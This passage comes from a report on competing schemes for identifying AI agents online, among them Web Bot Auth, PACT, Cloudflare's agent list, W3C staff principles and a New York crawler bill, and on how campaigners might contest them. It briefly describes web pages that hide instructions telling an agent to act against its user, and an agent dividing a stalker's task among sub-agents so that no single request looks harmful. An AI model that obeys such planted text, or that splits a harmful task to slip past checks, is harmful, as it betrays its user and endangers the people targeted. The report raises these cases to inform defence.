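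PACT needs the browser makers because the browser has to store the tokens and hand them over. The makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox, the companies most able to stop PACT, are helping to build it. Apple, whose Safari already has its own tokens, was not among the partners. The partners gave no launch date but said they would submit the design to a standards body. Engineers including Meunier, who co-wrote Web Bot Auth, have since begun to write IETF drafts that grew out of the idea. Rescorla and Barnes build their anonymous system for bots on the same drafts.

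### Trusted Agent Delegation

Becker's November 2026 post also announced the Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will work on how an agent can prove who it is and whom it works for. Web Bot Auth does not cover this. The coalition intends to take its proposals to standards bodies, including the IETF, but Rijo notes that Cloudflare did not name the coalition's members. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it includes Meta and OpenAI, whose agents Becker used as examples, or any group that represents users.

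Cloudflare did release some tools that week. Its customers can see which personal agents visit their sites, block some agents only on pages that carry advertisements, and act against a single account through a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code that stands for one of an agent's users. If one of 10,000 people using the same shopping agent keeps testing stolen cards, a shop can now use the code to block only that person, when previously it might have had to block all 10,000.

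A code that lets a site recognise a customer could also help companies connect that customer's visits, depending on how long the code lasts and whether different sites see the same one. Flanagan worries about such identifiers because an agent's requests can reveal more than a person's clicks. A traveller who browses several airlines' websites reveals less than one who asks an agent for a cheap flight that allows for a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

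### Who decides in each system

The table compares the systems as they stood in early December 2026:

| System | Who decides which agents to trust | Who else can refuse | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Each website | Operators, by not signing; the IETF, by not adopting the draft | Draft, but Cloudflare, Amazon and others already use it |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | Anchors, under their own policies | Websites, by not accepting an anchor | Draft |
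| Cloudflare's signed agents | Cloudflare | Websites, by blocking agents on the list | Product |
| Registries | Whoever keeps the list | Websites, by not importing it | Draft format, with Cloudflare's own list available |
| Visa's and Mastercard's schemes | The card network | Shops, by not accepting registered agents | Published protocols |
| PACT | Websites that issue tokens | Browser makers, and websites that ignore the tokens | Announcement, with related early drafts |
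| Trusted Agent Delegation | Not settled | Operators, who know which user an agent serves | Announcement, with some tools from Cloudflare |

Websites make the final decision about admitting agents in every working system, but their choices depend on what their security company offers. Cloudflare is involved in every row of the table, sometimes only through the drafts that Meunier helped write. Google is involved in both the signature draft and PACT, and runs its own Fraud Defense service.

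### What W3C's staff propose

W3C came to the subject later. Le Hegaret, its vice president for technical strategy, finished his paper on 20 October 2026, in time for the organisation's annual meeting in Dublin. The paper's proposals come from W3C staff, who asked members and the public for comments, so the members have not necessarily agreed to them. He reports that a year earlier many people expected agents to bypass websites and use connections made for software. He now thinks agents will keep using websites, because few services will build such connections and a browser lets a person step in.

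The staff want a new Agentic Web Working Group, and suggest principles for it. KIberblick summarises the main ones:

- **Consent.** An agent should get a person's real agreement before it does anything with serious consequences. The person should be able to see what it did, undo it where possible and withdraw its authority. For payments, the staff list spending limits, clear receipts and a way to complain.
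- **Proof of authority.** An agent should be able to show that it acts for someone without having that person's passwords.
- **Openness.** No agent should work only on its partners' websites, and access for AI should not replace the web that people can use themselves.
- **Protection from hidden instructions.** A web page can contain text that tells an agent to do something its user never wanted. The staff want W3C's security group to study how such attacks work.
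- **Privacy.** Reviews should cover what agents remember about people and how they move data between sites. One idea is a private mode in which an agent keeps no memory.

The staff also warn that people who are asked for consent too often will start to click without reading. They leave open how much agents should do through ordinary web pages. Under a proposal called WebMCP, a website would offer agents a list of actions, such as "add to basket", so they would not have to find the right button.

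The choice affects disabled people because screen readers rely on labels in a page's code that describe its buttons and images, and agents increasingly use the same labels. Flanagan's *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* (2026) notes that when companies adapt their sites for agents, the sites could become better or worse for people. The new group's draft charter, still a proposal in mid-November, lists two W3C accessibility groups among those it should work with. The staff also want guidelines against putting instructions for agents in the labels, where a screen reader would read them aloud.

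## Where agent infrastructure can be contested

Disputes over identifying AI agents are mostly about who should learn what about a website's visitors. Some critics accept signed requests but don't want one company to decide whose signature counts. Others want software to be free to read public pages without identifying itself. Website owners respond that they pay for visits they cannot trace. Some AI governance researchers also want agents to be traceable, so that someone can be held responsible when an agent does harm.

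By early December 2026, there was no known organised campaign against PACT and no known formal objection to PACT or Web Bot Auth. There was little to oppose, because the IETF had not adopted the signature draft and W3C had no PACT specification. The largest organised effort so far concerned a bill in New York.

### Objections to Cloudflare's list

Soon after Cloudflare began listing "signed agents" in August 2025, a programmer who calls himself Positive Blue published a post titled "The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers". In a passage Tsai reprints, he complained that Cloudflare had "told builders to apply for permission" and added, "An application form is not a standard." He agreed that agents need some form of identity, but he wanted each agent to carry proof of who had authorised it, in a form any website could check without relying on one company.

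The Torment Nexus newsletter essay *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* identified him as Jordi Montes, who had a commercial reason to want websites to let AI agents in because he had built a service that lets them make and accept payments. The essay still took his argument seriously, partly because Cloudflare has used its power over websites before. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, once cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, while admitting that this was a dangerous decision for an infrastructure company.

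Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, called the signatures "the right primitive" but objected to Cloudflare's control over which signers count as trustworthy. He thought its manual vetting was quality control for paying customers but gatekeeping for everyone else, and that a new or specialised agent would start at a disadvantage if websites relied on one network's list. He asked for a neutral directory and for standard ways for an agent to state its purpose, accept a site's terms and produce a receipt.

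Cloudflare argues that websites need to know which tools are visiting them, and that its customers remain free to block listed agents. It has also proposed a format in which anyone can publish a list, and says it wants "an open ecosystem of curators". The critics' comparison to a border checkpoint is exaggerated for now, because an unlisted agent can still visit any site that lets it through. It would become fair if most of Cloudflare's customers admitted listed agents and challenged all the others.

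### Visitors with a reason to stay anonymous

EFF (2026) made a broader objection in June. It supported one aim of the IETF's Web Bot Auth group, protecting sites from bots that overload them. But it called the group's plan for cryptographic bot identification dangerous, because sites could use it to block "competitors, dissidents, or anyone who hasn't paid". Flanagan describes a commercial motive for blocking agents. Some businesses are threatened by an agent that compares prices and completes a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade, and they might prefer to keep it out.

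Some legitimate work depends on a website not recognising the visitor. EFF cites The Markup, a non-profit news site, which investigated whether Amazon ranked its own brands above better-rated competitors. The Markup's crawlers identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers so that reporters could see what a shopper would see. If the crawlers had signed their requests, Amazon could have recognised them and shown them a different page. EFF also notes that Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation.

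Flanagan worries that identifiers could let companies connect one person's activities, and this concern applies to ordinary users too. Someone might use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, or to look for a new contract without current clients finding out.

### Why websites want names

Publishers complain that they don't know who is taking their articles or why. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* explains that stealth crawlers often ignore a site's published instructions and imitate human browsing, so a publisher may count them as readers. EFF concedes that AI bots sometimes slow sites down or take them offline, and that many publishers' fears about lost revenue are understandable. But it argues that the technical problem is excessive crawling, which sites can limit without requiring crawlers to identify themselves.

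That is hard for a site to do. If it allows each internet address 100 pages an hour, a crawler that rents 1,000 addresses can still take 100,000. Mozilla argues that a limit works only if it is tied to something an attacker cannot easily multiply, such as a paid subscription or a long-standing account. EFF's position therefore depends on a system that counts visitors without identifying them. PACT is meant to be one, and so is Rescorla and Barnes's anonymous alternative to Web Bot Auth. Both could give EFF much of what it wants, although neither would have helped The Markup if Amazon had learned that its visitor was a bot.

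### Researchers who want to trace harm

Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and various colleagues have argued that agents should carry identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching them to some of an agent's outputs, so that investigators could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company running it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an identifier would refer to a single running copy of an AI system, such as one chat session, much as an aircraft's identifier distinguishes one Boeing 747 from another. Chan and his co-authors thought identifiers were most justified where agents could do serious damage, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people.

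*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also describes how a harmful task could be divided among sub-agents. An agent working for a stalker could have one sub-agent find the victim's address and another find out when she leaves for work. Each request looks harmless on its own, but an identifier could link both sub-agents to the agent that created them. The identifier could also let someone stop that agent without shutting down every copy of the software.

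The same paper acknowledges that criminals could steal identifiers, or use them to target particular agents and their users. It also expresses doubt that every website could require one. A service that deals only with agents can refuse visitors without an identifier, but this is harder for an ordinary website, which also serves people and traditional software that have none.

Even a perfect identifier would not settle who pays for the damage an agent causes. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and gaps, found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to know whether the proposed identity systems would work at scale.

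Neither Web Bot Auth nor PACT would provide what these researchers want. A Web Bot Auth signature leads only to the operator's web address, and PACT deliberately hides where its tokens came from. Investigators would therefore lose little from a campaign against either. Campaigners and investigators will clash more over Trusted Agent Delegation, which is meant to connect agents to the people they act for.

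### The New York bill

The New York legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on 5 June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-October. It covers news sites with at least 1,000 monthly users in the state, wherever the publisher is based, and its definition of a crawler includes AI agents. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, explain that an operator would have to disclose its identity and every use it might make of the content. The state attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation. News organisations could also subpoena internet providers for the identities of suspected violators without first filing a lawsuit.

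Eighteen organisations, including EFF, wrote to Governor Hochul in August asking her to veto the bill. The Internet Archive (2026), which preserves old copies of websites, warned that the bill would harm useful bots along with abusive ones. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, also opposed it because it would cover price comparison, search indexing and security scanning.

EFF's summary of the bill said that crawling news sites without disclosure would become illegal, but omitted that the ban applies only when an undisclosed crawler burdens the site or causes the publisher economic harm. That condition may not protect much, because the bill doesn't explain how officials should decide what counts as economic harm. The objection to the subpoena power is better founded, since a publisher could learn a researcher's identity before any court had found that the researcher did anything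 wrong.

Publishers are organised too. According to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*, the News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media brands, wrote a similar federal bill. Three House members from both parties introduced it in July. Martinez and colleagues describe it as broader than New York's.

### Applying the earlier cases

Any forecast for Web Bot Auth and PACT is an inference from seven earlier campaigns, and nobody has campaigned against either system for long enough to test it. The conditions that mattered before point in different directions for the two:

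| Condition | Web Bot Auth | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Whose cooperation the sponsors need | Agent operators, and the websites or security companies that check signatures | Browser makers, websites that vouch for visitors, and websites that accept the tokens |
| Is industry split? | A little: some agent developers object to Cloudflare's list | Hardly, although Apple is not a partner |
| What happens if nobody acts | Companies go on using it | The partners go on designing it, with no launch date |
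| Who suffers from its weaknesses | Mainly outsiders, such as small operators and archives | Visitors without tokens, and websites if people sell tokens |
| Where a campaign might have most influence | Companies that keep lists | Standards bodies and browser makers |

As with EME, companies adopted Web Bot Auth before the standards body had decided. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for website owners, says that the security company HUMAN and the hosting company Vercel already check signatures from OpenAI's agent automatically. If the IETF rejected the draft, these companies could keep using it. The IETF group's charter also excludes rating bots' reputations, so the group could not settle the argument about Cloudflare's list.

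EFF says it and its allies have successfully resisted some of the most dangerous proposals at the IETF, but it doesn't name the proposals. The Web Bot Auth group has missed its deadlines, which fits EFF's account, but the group's members also disagreed about what problem they were solving.

A campaign about the list would look more like DearAOL's bargaining with AOL. Shops might support it, because a shop loses the sale if its security company turns away a customer's unlisted agent. Grigorik, speaking for Shopify in Search Engine Journal, described a similar risk while arguing for PACT. He warned that each unnecessary challenge can turn a purchase into "an abandoned cart".

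PACT is closer to where WEI was in early 2023. It is still a design, and it would need a new browser feature that websites could call. Adding that feature to Chrome would normally require approval from Chromium's API owners, as it would have for WEI. Critics still have time to influence PACT. rud.is (2026), a blog whose author has done internet-wide measurement, urged people to do so through the IETF's Privacy Pass group before anyone deployed it.

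The main concern in the blog is a "ratchet" that makes an optional token compulsory without anyone deciding it should be. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers a day. If 100 of them carry tokens, the shop cannot afford to turn away everyone else. Once 950 carry them, turning away the rest loses only 50 customers, which may cost the shop less than fraud does. People using Tor, feed readers or unusual browsers would probably be among the 50.

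Mozilla responds that visitors without a token could solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do today. But it also argues that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. If so, sites will have less reason to offer CAPTCHAs, and visitors without a token may have to log in.

### What has changed since the earlier campaigns

Mozilla, which opposed WEI in 2023, is now helping Google and Microsoft design PACT. It insists that a website should learn only whether a visitor is within the site's limit, and calls revealing anything more, such as which service vouched for the visitor, "unacceptable". Campaigners could hold Mozilla to that promise. But they no longer have a rival browser maker to denounce the proposal, and rud.is doubts that Mozilla's presence will restrain partners who gain from having few token issuers. Google, for example, earns money from visitors it can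 identify as real people.

Publishers and privacy groups have become opponents in this dispute. The DearAOL coalition united charities, unions and gun owners because they all wanted their email delivered. But a local newspaper may want every crawler to identify itself, while one of its reporters may need an anonymous crawler to investigate a company. EFF also shares an interest with large AI companies, which benefit from unrestricted crawling, so critics could accuse it of serving them, as SOPA's supporters accused activists of working for Google.

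The web would also keep changing if campaigners blocked a proposal. Mozilla reports that sites unable to tell a helpful agent from an abusive one are already blocking both, and are asking people for email addresses or telling them to turn off their VPNs. Websites kept fingerprinting their visitors after WEI was defeated, and they might rely on logins and Google's phone test if PACT is defeated too. Critics of PACT therefore have more reason than Clipper's opponents did to seek changes instead of a withdrawal.

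### What a campaign could ask for

AOL's promise to keep its free allowlist was the most valuable term senders won in 2006. A similar demand now would be that listing is always free and that unlisted agents face only the ordinary checks. rud.is asks the same of PACT, saying that sites may speed up visitors with tokens but must never penalise those without. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was keeping that promise, so they should also ask it to publish how often it turns away unlisted visitors.

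The precedent has limits, because AOL's users generally wanted the mail its filters stopped, whereas a website's owner may not want an agent to visit. Prince announced in July 2025 that Cloudflare would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid the sites. A free listing would not give an agent the right to read articles a publisher wants to sell.

EFF said in 2006 that it would welcome competing certifiers, and Cloudflare's registry format would make several lists possible. Since most website owners will probably keep the default, the useful demand is for Cloudflare to offer outside lists in the same menu as its own, so that a list kept by libraries or universities is as easy to choose as Cloudflare's.

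Supporting several issuers is harder under PACT because the token hides which one vouched for the visitor. Mozilla explains that a site must therefore give every newcomer the same starting allowance, which in practice must be low enough for the weakest issuer it trusts. If a site trusted both a bank and a free email service, fraudsters would use the email service. The site would then be tempted to stop trusting that service, and people without bank accounts would lose their tokens. Mozilla proposes scoring issuers from encrypted, combined reports of abuse, so that a site could identify bad issuers without learning who used them. A campaign that wants many issuers should ask for the scoring to be ready at launch.

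Campaigners could ask PACT's partners to commit to not requiring approved hardware. Google withdrew WEI, and it now lets people who fail its phone test solve a puzzle instead. Mozilla already opposes tying access to approved devices, but rud.is predicts that people will sell tokens and that websites will respond by demanding proof from a phone's protected chip. It would be difficult to ban issuers from ever checking hardware, because each sets its own criteria. A more practical rule would require every site that accepts tokens to trust at least one issuer that does not check the device.

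Refused developers also need reasons and a way to appeal, as AOL's block on links to DearAOL.com showed in 2006. Cloudflare says its dashboard does not show developers why Cloudflare rejected their bot, so they have to ask its support team. It also removes services from its allowlist for breaching its requirements. A campaign could ask Cloudflare to name the requirement a developer failed, answer within a fixed time, and have a different person review any appeal. Detailed reasons would help a fraudster pass next time, so Cloudflare could fairly refuse to explain how it detected a breach while still naming the rule it applied.
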